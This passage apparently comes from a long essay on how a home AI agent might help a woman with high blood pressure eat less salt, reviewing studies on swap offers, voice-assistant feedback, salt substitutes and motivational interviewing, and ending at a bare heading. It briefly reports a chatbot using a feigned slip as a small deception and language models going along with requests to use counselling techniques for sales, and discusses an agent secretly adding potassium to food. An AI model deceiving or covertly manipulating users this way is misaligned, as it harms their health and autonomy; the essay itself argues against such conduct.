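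Wu and colleagues detected no effect on blood pressure, but their trial was too small to test this well. They had planned for 1,966 participants and recruited less than a tenth as many. They estimate that the drop in salt would lower systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, by about 1 mmHg in people with high blood pressure. Their participants were also unusually committed, since they had to install the extension and shop online enough to qualify.

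SaltSwitch sometimes had no good alternative to offer for food like crisps. When a whole category was salty, it advised people to reconsider buying anything from that category. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell how many people took that advice, because the extension recorded switches but not products people decided not to buy.

Suggestions that come long after the choice may be less effective. In *Evaluation of an intervention to provide brief support and personalized feedback*, Piernas, Aveyard and colleagues (2020) gave patients with high cholesterol a ten-minute talk with a nurse or healthcare assistant, then monthly reports on their supermarket purchases with suggested swaps. These patients didn't cut their saturated fat significantly more than patients who got no help, but the trial had only 113 people and could have missed a modest benefit.

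Interviews in *Using Supermarket Loyalty Card Data to Provide Personalised Advice* help explain why people refuse swaps. Some participants said the suggestions were often for food they had bought for other people in the house. One woman kept buying a product she liked but ate less of it. An acceptance rate would count that as a failure, even though she had followed the advice in her own way. If the woman with high blood pressure refuses the nuts and then eats half a bag of crisps, her agent shouldn't conclude that she has given up on eating less salt.

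### A voice assistant that comments on the order

In *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!*, Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues (2024) tested whether a voice assistant should comment on people's food. Thirty students and staff at the University of Luxembourg each ordered three meals from "Food Genie" through a speaker, choosing between two dishes for each course. A hidden researcher selected the assistant's replies.

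Food Genie made no comment on the first meal. During one of the other two, it said right after a choice that the dish was high in cholesterol and asked whether the person wanted to reconsider. During the other, it waited until the person had picked all three courses, then asked whether they would like feedback on one of them. Everyone said yes, and it told them the dish was high in salt. Asking first is often called feedback on request, but "feedback with permission" is more accurate because Food Genie raised the subject.

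Participants found Food Genie more persuasive when it commented than when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.9 points when it commented without permission and 0.7 when it had permission. They rated commenting without permission one point less appropriate than not commenting, on an eleven-point scale. Commenting with permission scored about 0.7 points lower than not commenting, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. After either kind of comment, people were more likely to listen to the menu again and reconsider. They also took about 0.7 seconds longer to answer after a comment made without permission than after no comment.

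It is less clear how often people changed their orders. Dubiel and colleagues report more changes after either kind of comment than after no comment, with no significant difference between the two kinds. But elsewhere they write that the unasked comment made people curious but didn't lead them to change their orders. The safest conclusion is that comments made people reconsider, and that asking permission first didn't clearly change what they ordered.

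The experiment can't isolate the effect of permission, because the two comments also came at different times and concerned different nutrients. The meal without comments always came first, so people may have listened again later partly because they were used to the system. They also weren't going to eat the food.

The interviews give a clearer reason to ask first. Eleven participants preferred being asked, nine noticed no difference, and nobody preferred the unasked comment. One recalled thinking, "Who are you to be telling me that?" But most of those with a preference would rather hear such comments from a machine than from a waiter, often because a machine seemed less judgemental. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with AI-simulated diners, who also liked the assistant's neutral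 tone. This is weak support, since a language model can produce plausible opinions about such comments without ever having experienced them.

Asking permission can put pressure on people too. If an assistant says it has feedback on your dinner, it's hard not to want to hear it. One participant felt guilty about ignoring the advice because the voice sounded so human. Another thought the feedback at the end came too late and felt like an attempt to talk them out of a choice they had already made. A home agent can avoid some of this by asking the woman in advance whether she wants feedback, when it asks how she'd like her snacks listed. It can then still comment at the right time.

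### What makes an offer open

An offer is open if the user can see it, knows the real reason for it, can refuse it with one action, and doesn't get it again once she has refused. When the woman asks for crisps, the agent could say, "I can bring unsalted nuts instead, since you wanted less salt. Nuts or crisps?" It should bring the crisps if she says "crisps", and also if she doesn't answer, because she has already asked for them.

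In Forwood and colleagues' store, refusing a swap took no more effort than accepting one, since shoppers could add either their original product or an alternative from the same window. An agent that accepts "yes" immediately but answers "no" with "are you sure?" makes refusing harder. Requiring a reason would be even worse, since the user doesn't owe the agent an explanation.

Grummon and colleagues' swaps were visible and came with a reason, but the store made a new offer whenever a shopper tried to add a low-graded product, no matter how many offers she had refused. Such persistence is tolerable in a trial with two such visits, but a home agent could be making offers every evening for years.

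Even an openly offered swap can make people feel worse. All three kinds of swap in the trial slightly increased feelings such as guilt, shame and worry, although 85% of the people asked approved of shops offering health swaps. Grummon and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether such feelings are a harm or an appropriate response to the information. A little worry may be useful if the woman learns something new about her soup from the offer. But if she already knows that crisps are salty, the agent is only making her feel worse about eating them.

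### When repeated offers become nagging

Psychologists call the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom to choose reactance. In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) studied it with 158 American adults and a chatbot. Some participants imagined that they had high blood pressure and had decided to cut down on salt and fat, but now wanted a large fast-food meal with fries and a Coke. Others imagined decisions about sleep or money, and everyone also considered a choice that affected society, such as whether to fly.

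The chatbot responded in one of three styles. The direct version told people what they should and shouldn't do, while the polite version asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third version voiced disapproval as if by accident and then corrected itself. On a seven-point scale, people rated the threat to their freedom at 2.0 for the polite version and about 2.8 for the other two. They were also less angry with the polite version and found it the most persuasive, at 3.4, compared with 2.6 for the direct version and 3.0 for the third.

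Some participants found the polite chatbot boring, and Cox and colleagues see promise in the fake slip because it was more surprising and engaging. But the slip is a small deception, since the chatbot only pretends to have revealed its opinion by accident, and a home agent doesn't need to be engaging when it comments on salt.

Cox and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to agree to a request, and found it less threatening, if it ended with a reminder that they were free to refuse. An agent can use such a reminder honestly only if it accepts a refusal.

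These experiments tested only one or two comments per person, and even a polite remark about salt may become irritating if it is repeated every evening. The closest evidence comes from computer programming. In *Need Help?* (2024), only 47% of people who used an AI assistant that persistently made suggestions preferred it to one that waited for questions. Many called it "distracting" or "annoying", while people who used less insistent versions mostly liked the suggestions. Someone who wants a snack may mind interruptions less than a programmer who is trying to concentrate, but may be more bothered by being judged.

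A designer who looks only at acceptance rates may not notice the problem. Suppose the woman has a 27% chance of accepting each offer, regardless of her earlier answers. She takes the nuts on 27% of evenings if the agent stops after one refusal, and on 61% if it asks up to three times. Her taste for nuts is the same in both cases, and she may say yes the third time just to end the conversation.

Stopping the suggestions too soon also has a downside. People using SaltSwitch made about as many switches in the last month as in the first, which suggests that some kept picking the salty product and then accepting the alternative. If the extension had stopped offering swaps after a few weeks, they might have gone back to buying the salty one.

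An agent can handle this by tracking each swap separately. If the woman usually accepts low-salt soup, it can keep offering the soup. If she turns down nuts on three different evenings, it should ask whether she wants it to stop suggesting them. If she says yes, she might still want help with the soup, but the agent should get her crisps without comment from then on, unless a less salty version comes out.

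## Salt substitutes and other changes made by the cook

With a healthier swap, the woman eats something other than what she chose. An agent that cooks can instead make the soup she asked for with a different salt. Salt substitutes replace part of the sodium chloride in ordinary salt with potassium chloride. Eating less sodium lowers blood pressure, and so does eating more potassium. *Potassium-enriched salt for patients with hypertension*, an Australian position statement, cites taste tests in several countries in which most people couldn't tell the substitute from ordinary salt.

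### Villages that changed their salt

The largest trial, the Salt Substitute and Stroke Study (SSaSS), took place in 600 villages in rural China. *Effect of salt substitution on cardiovascular events and death* (Neal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 20,995 people who had had a stroke or were at least 60 and had high blood pressure. Participants in half the villages switched to a salt that was one-quarter potassium chloride, while the rest kept using ordinary salt. Over nearly five years, the group using the new salt had a 14% lower rate of stroke, a 13% lower rate of major cardiovascular events and a 12% lower death rate, or about five fewer deaths a year per 1,000 people.

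These benefits came with a fairly small drop in systolic blood pressure, 3.3 mmHg on average. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) investigated its cause in *The contribution of sodium reduction and potassium increase to the blood pressure*. Urine samples showed that people on the new salt excreted about 350 mg less sodium and 800 mg more potassium a day than people on ordinary salt. The researchers' rough estimates, which varied by model, attributed between 12% and 39% of the drop to the reduced sodium and the rest to the added potassium. So if the agent makes this change because the woman said "less salt", it will help her blood pressure mainly by giving her more potassium, which she never mentioned.

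A salt substitute may also help her less than it helped the villagers. Shimamura, Turk and colleagues (2022) point out in *Potassium-Enriched Salt to Lower Stroke Risk* that people in rural China get most of their sodium from salt they add while cooking, while North Americans get most of theirs from manufactured food. The woman's crisps come already salted, so replacing the salt used in cooking would not reduce the sodium in them.

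Many trials show that salt substitutes lower blood pressure, but the evidence that they reduce deaths depends on one trial, SSaSS. *Comparative effects of salt substitutes on blood pressure, cardiovascular events and mortality* (2026) pooled 34 trials and found that the most common kinds of substitute lowered systolic pressure by about 4.5 mmHg. When SSaSS was excluded, the reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant, and no trial outside China had contributed data on deaths. *Lifestyle Changes for the Treatment of Hypertension* describes a trial in six Peruvian villages that found a drop of only 1.3 mmHg, though most of the villagers had normal blood pressure to begin with. Among the villagers with normal blood pressure, those who had the new salt were half as likely to develop high blood pressure as those who didn't.

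### Care homes whose kitchens switched

*Experience with 2 years’ intervention to progressively reduce salt supply to kitchens* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes the DECIDE-Salt trial, in which care home kitchens cooked for 1,612 residents aged 55 or over, whereas the villagers had cooked for themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 48 homes in northern China to cook with either ordinary salt or a substitute for two years. The substitute was 25% potassium chloride and contained flavourings such as mushroom and lemon.

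Systolic pressure averaged 7.1 mmHg lower in the homes with the substitute, more than twice the difference in SSaSS. Major cardiovascular events were about 40% less common, though the true reduction could be from 4% to 62%. Deaths didn't differ significantly. According to Patient Care Online's *Salt substitute lowers risk of hypertension among older adults*, among residents who started with normal blood pressure, it rose by 7 mmHg in those given ordinary salt and hardly changed in those given the substitute.

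*Blood Pressure Reduction Effects of Salt Substitutes in Different Application Settings* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 21 trials, with substitutes lowering systolic pressure by 7.7 mmHg when someone else prepared the food and by 4.2 mmHg when people cooked at home. Only three of the trials studied food prepared by someone else, and two of the researchers had also worked on DECIDE-Salt. But it is plausible that substitutes work better in shared kitchens because the people eating have "little or no autonomy" over how much goes into their meals. People who cook at home can go back to the old salt, whether by choice or because a husband complains. An agent that does all the cooking could leave the woman with about as little say over her salt as a care home resident has.

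DECIDE-Salt also tested a gradual cut in salt. Half the homes, some with each kind of salt, were to reduce the kitchen's supply by 5% to 10% every three months until it was 40% lower. Residents' tastes were supposed to adapt at each step so that nobody would notice, but residents in these homes had about twice the odds of calling the food bland, and some added salt of their own. The researchers had also announced the programme with a lecture and posters, even though residents weren't meant to notice the change.

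Over the two years, these kitchens used only about 14% less salt per person than the others, and blood pressure was no lower on average. In a later analysis, Yuan and colleagues found that systolic pressure was 3 mmHg lower at the final visit, when the cuts should have been deepest. That might be a real effect that took time to appear. But diastolic pressure, the lower number in a reading, was slightly higher in the same homes at two earlier visits, and the researchers chose this analysis after the planned one showed no effect.

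The cooks made both changes, and residents didn't have to choose anything. The change that preserved the food's taste worked much better than the one that made it blander.

### Why a new salt may outlast a new diet

Programmes that ask people to change their whole diet often work for a while. In 2020, Long Ge and colleagues pooled 121 trials of diet programmes such as Atkins and Weight Watchers, with nearly 22,000 participants. After six months, people on low-carbohydrate and low-fat diets had lost 4 to 5 kg more than people who ate as usual, and their systolic blood pressure was about 5 mmHg lower. By twelve months, they had regained some of the weight, and the improvements in blood pressure and cholesterol had largely disappeared, except on the Mediterranean diet. A newer review, *Comparison with Dietary Groups of Various Macronutrient Ratios on Body Weight*, notes that poor adherence is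 still a problem in diet research.

At six months, these diets had lowered blood pressure more than the salt substitute did in SSaSS. But the villagers' blood pressure was still reduced after nearly five years on the substitute.

One likely reason is that switching salt takes fewer decisions than dieting. A dieter has to stick to her diet at about a thousand meals a year, and a bad week can make her give up, while someone who switches salt decides only when she buys a new packet. She also has little to miss, since her dinners taste the same.

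The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the diets were mostly for losing weight, and losing weight makes people hungrier. Nobody has randomly assigned people to a named diet or a new salt and followed both groups for five years. The villagers also got their salt free. In interviews for *Factors Associated With the Use of a Salt Substitute in Rural China*, people who had received free substitute said they used it in all their cooking, but several were reluctant to buy it once the trial ended because it cost 20% to 50% more than ordinary salt.

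A switch to a new ingredient lasts only as long as someone keeps buying it. A home agent that does the shopping could do this for years without the woman having to think about it. This is convenient if she agreed to the change, but if she didn't, nothing in her routine will prompt her to question it.

### Who agreed to the new salt

The villagers in SSaSS knew about the change. *The effect of salt substitution on frequency and severity of headache*, a later report from the same trial, states that all participants gave informed consent. The researchers also told them to use the new salt more sparingly than the old, according to NEJM Journal Watch. But families usually share meals, so relatives who hadn't enrolled probably ate the new salt too.

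In DECIDE-Salt, the researchers agreed the plan with each home's administrator and the government agencies responsible for the homes. Residents who took part in the surveys and measurements also gave written consent. But the kitchens served the same food to everyone, including 32 residents who refused the first survey and 59 who missed it because they were bedridden or severely ill.

There is a case for letting care home managers make this decision. They already choose the menu, and a kitchen that makes one stew for forty people can't give each of them a veto over the salt. The managers could still tell everyone what has changed and keep ordinary salt for those who want it. This justification doesn't apply to an agent in a home of two people, because it can ask them both.

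### Does an unnoticed change wrong anyone?

Food companies have quietly changed their products for years. *Reducing Sodium in Foods* describes the British approach as "reduction by stealth" and cites a study in which researchers took a quarter of the sodium out of white bread over six weeks, and people generally couldn't taste the difference. In interviews for *The food industry's role in influencing consumer demand*, one Australian manager said, "Sometimes you don't even need to tell the consumer it's healthier." A marketing executive said customers write angry letters if a company tells them it has cut the sugar in a product by 30%.

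The same thinking could apply in a kitchen. If the agent puts slightly less salt in the soup each month and the woman enjoys it as much as ever, she gets the dish she asked for and perhaps lower blood pressure. It's hard to say what she has lost. Cooks have always decided how much salt to use, and nobody expects a restaurant to announce it. Telling her might even make her enjoy the soup less, since people who expect low-salt soup to be dull may find it dull.

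This argument assumes that the cook knows about everything that matters to her. But she may have reasons to object that she has never mentioned. Someone with Addison's disease, an adrenal gland disorder, may need plenty of salt. Someone else may already be cutting down on salt in other ways and want to know how much she is eating. If the cook keeps the change secret, neither can correct it. The cook also can't be sure that she enjoys the soup as much as before. She might like it a little less each month and assume that she is losing her taste for soup.

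The comparison with a restaurant also fails once she asks how much salt is in her food. A chef has no secret plan to protect and can answer, but an agent with one would have to lie or abandon it. Even the quietly changed bread usually has its salt content on the packet, whereas a bowl of soup has no label, so the agent is her only source of information.

Making small cuts in ordinary salt without telling her is a minor wrong, because she can taste the soup and add more, and she did say she wanted less. The agent should still tell her. Secretly adding potassium is much more serious.

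### How a hidden swap can injure

Damaged kidneys may not remove extra potassium from the blood as healthy ones do. Too much potassium in the blood (hyperkalaemia) can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill. Among the residents in DECIDE-Salt who had blood tests, 7.0% of those who ate the substitute had a high potassium reading, compared with 2.4% of those who ate ordinary salt. Low potassium was less common with the substitute (0.7% against 3.0%).

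The researchers found no sign that the high readings had led to illness or death. But under the trial's safety plan, anyone with a high reading saw a doctor, who could take them off the substitute. Residents who were bedridden or severely ill were also less likely to have had a blood test. The result is reassuring for a care home that tests people's blood, but much less so for a household where nobody knows the salt has changed.

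SSaSS found no significant increase in serious illness from high potassium. However, Shimamura and colleagues note that the trial excluded people with "serious kidney disease" and didn't directly measure potassium in the blood. They also describe a model in which all of China switches to salt substitutes. In that model, among people with chronic kidney disease, the switch would cause about 11,000 more deaths from high potassium but prevent about 21,000 by improving cardiovascular health.

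A health ministry might accept that trade, but the people who died wouldn't be the people who were saved, and some of them could have protected themselves if they had known what they were eating. In the Peruvian villages, the researchers told people that the salt, "Salt Liz", wasn't suitable for anyone with kidney problems. According to *Implementation of a salt substitute intervention using social marketing in resourced-limited communities*, some villagers stayed out of the programme for that reason, which they couldn't have done if their salt had been swapped secretly.

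The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Use of lower-sodium salt substitutes* (2025) says eating less sodium comes first. For adults who still use table salt, it suggests a substitute that contains potassium. This recommendation is conditional, partly because every trial in the review behind it excluded people whom extra potassium might harm. It doesn't apply to children, pregnant women, people with kidney disease, or people who take potassium supplements or drugs that make the body retain potassium. It also doesn't cover restaurant or manufactured food. If anyone in a household is at risk, WHO says nobody should use the substitute in a meal that person will share.

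The woman in the example may well be at risk herself. Years of high blood pressure can damage the kidneys, and several common blood pressure tablets raise potassium. So many of the people who would benefit most from the new salt need to check before using it. An agent that reorders her tablets might recognise one of these drugs, but it can't tell from a prescription how well her kidneys work.

Secrecy could also mislead her doctor. If a routine test shows high potassium, the doctor will probably ask whether she has changed her diet. She will honestly say no, and the doctor may stop a tablet she needs while the agent keeps adding potassium to her soup.

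### One salt setting for a household

This suggests a setting that the woman chooses once and can change whenever she likes. When she isn't waiting for dinner, the agent could say, "I could cook with a salt that's part potassium. It usually lowers blood pressure a little, and most people can't taste it. But it's dangerous for some people with kidney disease or on certain tablets, so it would be best to check with your doctor first. Or I could use less ordinary salt." The agent keeps using ordinary salt until she decides. If she wants the substitute, it waits until she says her doctor has approved it.

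Her husband eats the soup as well, so he has to agree to the potassium salt and should check that it is safe with his own kidneys and tablets. If he can't have it or doesn't want it, the agent can cook with very little salt and put both salts on the table in labelled cellars. When guests come, it should go back to ordinary salt, since few people tell their hosts about their kidney function.

The ordinary salt stays in the cupboard, and if she asks for it, the agent uses it that evening without asking why. Emma's wine rule needed an overnight delay to protect her from a craving, but no craving is involved here, so the change can take effect at once. The agent should also go back to ordinary salt after a new prescription or a worrying blood test, until she has checked again.

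The setting can also cover shopping, but the agent has to read the labels. Some reduced-salt foods contain potassium chloride, so a low-salt stock cube could contain the ingredient the household had decided to avoid. When the agent buys a salt substitute, it should look for one with added iodine, because WHO found that just under half of those on sale have any.

This arrangement keeps most of what the defender of unnoticed changes wanted. The woman gets the soup she likes, and nobody lectures her over dinner. If she worries that knowing will spoil the taste, she can ask the agent to make the change sometime in the next two months without telling her when. She still agrees to the new salt but doesn't know the date, much as people agree to join a trial without knowing which treatment they'll get. The agent should record the date where she or her doctor can look it up, and tell her if she asks.

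Telling her first also answers the objection to secrecy, because she can refuse the change or stop it later. She would probably still get most of the health benefit. Everyone in SSaSS knew which salt they were using, and the salt substitute still prevented strokes.

If the agent is open about the substitution, some people will turn down a salt they would never have noticed, and a few of them may have strokes that it would have prevented. If the woman refuses because "potassium chloride" sounds like a laboratory chemical, the agent can mention that ordinary salt is a chloride too. If she still says no, it should make the soup with ordinary salt.

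## Motivational interviewing, by counsellors and by a language model

A salt substitute in the soup doesn't reduce the salt the woman gets from crisps. She will eat fewer crisps only if she wants to, at least on some evenings. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method for people who are ambivalent about a change. The counsellor draws out the person's own reasons for changing instead of supplying them.

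The American psychologist William Miller first described motivational interviewing in 1983 as a way of talking with problem drinkers, and then developed it with Stephen Rollnick, a psychologist at Cardiff University. It came from Miller's practice rather than from a theory. Miller and Rollnick (2009), in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, recall that colleagues in Norway got Miller to spell out rules he had been following without knowing it. Counsellors have since used the method for smoking, exercise and diet, and to encourage people in Zambia to make their drinking water safe.

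### How the method works

Miller and Rollnick divide the conversation into four processes, which overlap and can repeat. The fourth edition of Miller and Rollnick's *Motivational Interviewing* (2023) gives each process a chapter with a question in its title:

- Engaging ("Can We Walk Together?"): the two people get on well enough to work together.
- Focusing ("Where Are We Going?"): they settle on a subject, such as evening snacks.
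- Evoking ("Why Would You Go There?"): the counsellor draws out the client's reasons for changing.
- Planning ("How Will You Get There?"): the client commits to a change and works out how to make it.

The counsellor uses four techniques throughout. Open questions invite more than a yes or no. Affirmations recognise something the client has done or is good at. Reflections repeat back what the client said or seemed to mean, and summaries combine several of these points.

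While evoking, the counsellor listens for change talk, which is anything the client says in favour of changing, such as "I'm worried about my blood pressure." The opposite is sustain talk, such as "I need something salty after work." The counsellor tries to encourage more change talk and less sustain talk, on the theory that people are persuaded by what they hear themselves say.

Motivational interviewing involves resisting the urge to correct people, which Miller and Rollnick call the righting reflex. When a patient with high blood pressure mentions eating crisps every night, most nurses want to explain why that's a bad idea. But a patient who is unsure about giving them up already knows the arguments on both sides. If the nurse argues for stopping, the patient will probably defend eating them.

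The counsellor can still give advice, but should ask first. NEJM's *Motivational Interviewing* (2023), a guide for clinicians, calls this "Ask/Tell/Ask". The clinician asks what the patient wants to talk about, says what she herself would like to discuss or explain, and checks with the patient before going on.

### A conversation about crisps

Suppose the woman sees a nurse trained in the method. The nurse asks what she'd like to talk about, and she picks her evening snacks. The nurse asks, "What would you like to be different about your evenings?" (open question). The woman says she worries about her blood pressure because her father had a stroke at 60, but she unwinds with a bag of crisps. The nurse says, "Your father's stroke is on your mind" (reflection). The woman agrees and says she has cooked without salt all week. The nurse replies, "You've kept that up for a whole week, even though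 the food must taste different" (affirmation).

The woman says cooking is the easy part. By ten she's tired, and the crisps are in the cupboard. "So you don't want a stroke like your father's, you've already changed how you cook, and the hard part is having crisps in reach when you're tired," says the nurse (summary). "What might you try?" (open question). She thinks she could buy smaller bags. The nurse asks if she'd like to hear what has helped other people (asking permission). When she says yes, the nurse mentions plain popcorn and asks what she thinks of it. She says it might work on weeknights.

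A nurse who lectures would start by telling the woman that crisps are full of salt, that salt raises blood pressure, and that she should switch to nuts. The woman says she hardly uses salt in anything else. The nurse says the crisps still count. The woman says she has to have something at the end of the day. Everything the nurse said was true, but the woman has defended crisps twice and hasn't said why she wants to cut down. People in Cox and colleagues' chatbot experiment also found direct instructions more threatening to their freedom than polite questions.

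Pushing for a plan too early can weaken a client's commitment to change. Miller and Rollnick describe a trial with drug users in which the manual told counsellors to finish a single session with a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients sounded more committed as the session went on, and they stayed almost entirely off drugs for the next year. The rest had also begun to sound more committed, but their commitment fell to zero when the planning began. They went on using drugs, though about half as often as before. A skilled counsellor would have noticed their reluctance and dropped the plan. A home agent instructed to end every conversation with a goal could make the same mistake in thousands of homes.

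### A counsellor who takes sides

When the woman said that she worried about a stroke but that crisps helped her unwind, the nurse responded only to the worry about a stroke. The nurse was using the method correctly. NEJM tells clinicians to "selectively strengthen the side that wants to change", and Miller and Rollnick write that in a good session people are "literally talking themselves into change".

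Motivational interviewing grew out of the client-centred counselling of Carl Rogers, who hated rewarding some kinds of talk over others. But according to Miller and Rollnick, his student Charles Truax published findings in 1966 suggesting that Rogers did this himself. If even Rogers couldn't avoid favouring some answers, a counsellor may do better to favour them knowingly. Miller took roughly this view at a conference in 2010. In *Comments on "MI in Equipoise"* (2012), he says that counsellors can clearly steer people and should decide consciously whether to do so. He adds that people worry more about steering when the client doesn't know it is happening.

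In *Motivational Interviewing*, an article on the ethics of the method, Miller (1994) distinguishes three things critics might mean when they call the method manipulation: that it works, that counsellors use it on people who haven't asked to change, and that it may work in ways people don't notice.

A good argument also works, so effectiveness is no objection by itself. The woman has asked for help to change if she told the nurse she wanted to eat less salt, but not if the nurse brought up salt because of a number on her chart. The last worry is the hardest to dismiss. She would notice that the nurse was warm and interested, but she might not notice that the nurse never responded to her reasons for eating crisps.

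In a question-and-answer session, *Understanding Motivational Interviewing*, Miller says he sees no conflict between the method and a person's autonomy, because the counsellor draws out the person's own motives and ideas. He and Rollnick also hold that the method can't create a motive where none exists.

Isra Black and Lisa Forsberg dispute this in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (2020), arguing that reinforcing any remark in favour of a change may influence what people do, even if the remark has little to do with their deeper values. A counsellor who passes over good reasons against the change could also leave the client with a worse decision. Using the client's own words doesn't prevent this, because the counsellor can still repeat only the ones that favour the change.

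There is some evidence that change talk doesn't just reveal what people already want. In *Coerced Change-Talk with Conversational Agents Promotes Confidence in Behavior Change* (2019), Stefan Olafsson, Teresa O'Leary and Timothy Bickmore reported that people grew more confident about changing after a software agent pushed them into voicing change talk. Confidence isn't the same as motivation, but the result suggests that change talk can affect people even when they are pushed into it.

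Still, there is a decent case for taking sides when someone has asked for help. Miller and Rollnick point out that an ambivalent person has usually been weighing the pros and cons for a long time and is stuck. The woman already thinks about her reasons for eating crisps at ten o'clock every evening, so spending ten minutes with a nurse on her reasons for cutting down may restore some balance.

### Safeguards and objections

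Miller and Rollnick rely on safeguards as well as the counsellor's good intentions. One is that counsellor and client agree on a focus. This protects the woman from a nurse with a private agenda, but she can agree to talk about snacks without agreeing to eat fewer of them. Miller and Rollnick also accept using the method with clients who have little choice about attending, such as those sent by a court or an employer, provided that the change is in the client's own interest.

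Focusing on motivation can also be a mistake. Smith and Kyriacou (2025), in *Target behaviour?*, criticise the use of motivational interviewing in British social work with families. They argue that it assumes people are free to change, and that in places with widespread poverty it risks making them responsible for problems they didn't cause. If the woman eats crisps for dinner because her shift ends after the shops close, she needs someone to put a low-salt dinner in the fridge, which a home agent can do, rather than a conversation about her feelings about salt.

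Another safeguard is to stay neutral on decisions where the counsellor shouldn't take sides, such as organ donation, which is Miller's example. For these, Miller and Rollnick suggest a decisional balance, in which the client goes through the good and bad points of changing and of carrying on as before, with equal time for each. Miller says the question of whether to stay neutral rarely came up in his own field, addiction, because nobody worries about whether to help someone stop injecting a mixture of cocaine and heroin.

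Crisps fall somewhere in between. A sensible adult with high blood pressure can decide that a bag in the evening is worth it. If the woman has asked for help with cutting down on salt, the nurse can encourage her to eat fewer crisps. If she never set that goal, or may have dropped it, a decisional balance is fairer, because it lets her say that crisps help her unwind without the nurse changing the subject.

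Counsellors can't always tell from the values behind the method which approach to use, because they are supposed to respect the client's autonomy and also act out of compassion for the client's welfare. Black and Forsberg imagine a cancer doctor who is right that another round of chemotherapy would be best for a patient who has decided against it. A compassionate doctor would have reason to use the method to win the patient's consent, but doing so would fail to respect the patient's autonomy. The same conflict arises, with much lower stakes, with the woman who decides that taste matters more to her than blood pressure.

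Miller and Rollnick also say it would be unethical to use the method for the counsellor's own benefit, such as to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or get people to join a study. This rule is useful for home agents because it would bar a shopping assistant that earns a margin on popcorn from drawing out someone's reasons for giving up crisps. The rule is harder to apply to a coaching app that charges by the month. Its maker profits while the woman keeps working on her goal, and might lose her as a customer if she reached it or happily gave it up.

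Black and Forsberg point out that an unselfish counsellor can also be wrong about what is good for someone. A selfish one may claim that the client wanted the result. In another of their examples, a bookmaker uses motivational interviewing to encourage a thrill-seeker to place risky bets. The thrill-seeker does want to bet, but that hardly justifies what the bookmaker does.

Language models don't reliably enforce the ban on selling. *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (2025) tested models on both the techniques and the ethics of the method. They did fairly well on the techniques but often went along with requests to use them unethically, for example in sales. Prompting the models to consider the ethics first improved their answers. The models tested are old by now, but a company that wants to sell popcorn this way can leave such a prompt out.

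Black and Forsberg conclude that motivational interviewing contains no test for when it is right to use it. People have to weigh the likely benefit, the threat to autonomy and the alternatives in each case, and accept that the method may sometimes be manipulative. They think the risk is worth taking to help people with HIV keep taking their medication, which protects both the patients and their partners. They also say the method may be better than the usual alternatives, and lecturing patients isn't neutral either.

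The benefit of fewer crisps is smaller and goes almost entirely to the woman, so it justifies less risk of manipulating her. But a home agent can remove much of that risk by telling her what it is doing. It could say, "You asked for help with salt, so I'll mostly ask about your reasons for cutting down. If you'd rather weigh up both sides, we can do that." Telling her this might weaken the effect, though when researchers disclosed nudges through signs and warnings, the disclosure did little to weaken them. The agent's summary should also mention that crisps help her unwind, because a plan that ignores this probably won't last.

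### Effects on weight, exercise and diet

Motivational interviewing has a small, temporary effect on weight. In 2022 Moscho Michalopoulou and colleagues pooled 46 trials with 11,077 people. After six months, people in weight programmes that used motivational interviewing had lost 0.88 kg more than people who got minimal care. These programmes had no advantage over similar ones that didn't use it.

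Zhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) combined 97 trials with 27,811 people in *Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes*. People in programmes that included motivational interviewing took about 1,300 more steps a day than people in comparison groups, or roughly a quarter of an hour's walking. The effect shrank over time, and there was no evidence that it lasted beyond a year. When the comparison group got a programme of similar intensity without motivational interviewing, Zhu and colleagues found no difference.

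The simplest explanation is that people benefit from regular attention, whatever method the counsellor uses, even if it is only half an hour with someone interested in how much they walk. It is also possible that many counsellors in these trials weren't doing motivational interviewing very well. They ranged from undergraduates to experienced psychologists, and the trials reported so little about session quality that Zhu and colleagues couldn't separate good sessions from bad. They rated the certainty of the evidence on total activity as low.

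Research on motivational interviewing in general has the same gap. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method does better than no treatment for alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use, but that most studies never checked whether the counsellors were following it.

Fewer trials have measured what people ate, and many of those relied on people's own reports. In 2010 Gwen Alexander and colleagues published a trial in which 2,540 members of American health plans used one of three online programmes to eat more fruit and vegetables. After a year, all three groups reported eating at least two more servings a day. The group that also got email counselling based on motivational interviewing reported the biggest increase, 2.8 servings, but the other groups reported most of that improvement without it.

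*Motivational Interviewing to Promote Healthy Lifestyle Behaviors* (Bahri, 2025) reviews other trials, some of which sound more impressive than they are. Bahri reports that fruit and vegetable intake rose sixfold in a 12-week Ugandan programme, but this comes from an odds ratio of 6.31, which compares people's odds of reaching some level of intake, not the amount they ate. Another programme reportedly cut 225 kilocalories a day, but the p-value was 0.85, so chance alone would often produce a difference that big.

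In a trial by Ken Resnicow and colleagues, fruit and vegetable intake rose by about the same amount whether or not the advice was written in the style of motivational interviewing. But among people who said they preferred to make their own decisions about health, those who got that style added 1.07 servings a day, compared with 0.43 for those who got ordinary advice. Testing enough subgroups will turn up some differences by chance, so this result needs to be replicated. If it is, a home agent should ask people whether they'd rather talk through their health decisions or just be given advice.

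Bahri finds little good evidence that changes in diet last more than a year. He also suggests that the method works better for simple changes, such as adding fruit, than for demanding ones, such as keeping to a low-salt diet for heart failure. The woman doesn't have heart failure, and swapping crisps for popcorn on weeknights is closer to adding fruit. But if she wants her blood pressure to stay lower for five years, there is better evidence for switching the salt in her kitchen than for any conversation.

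### CounselLLM

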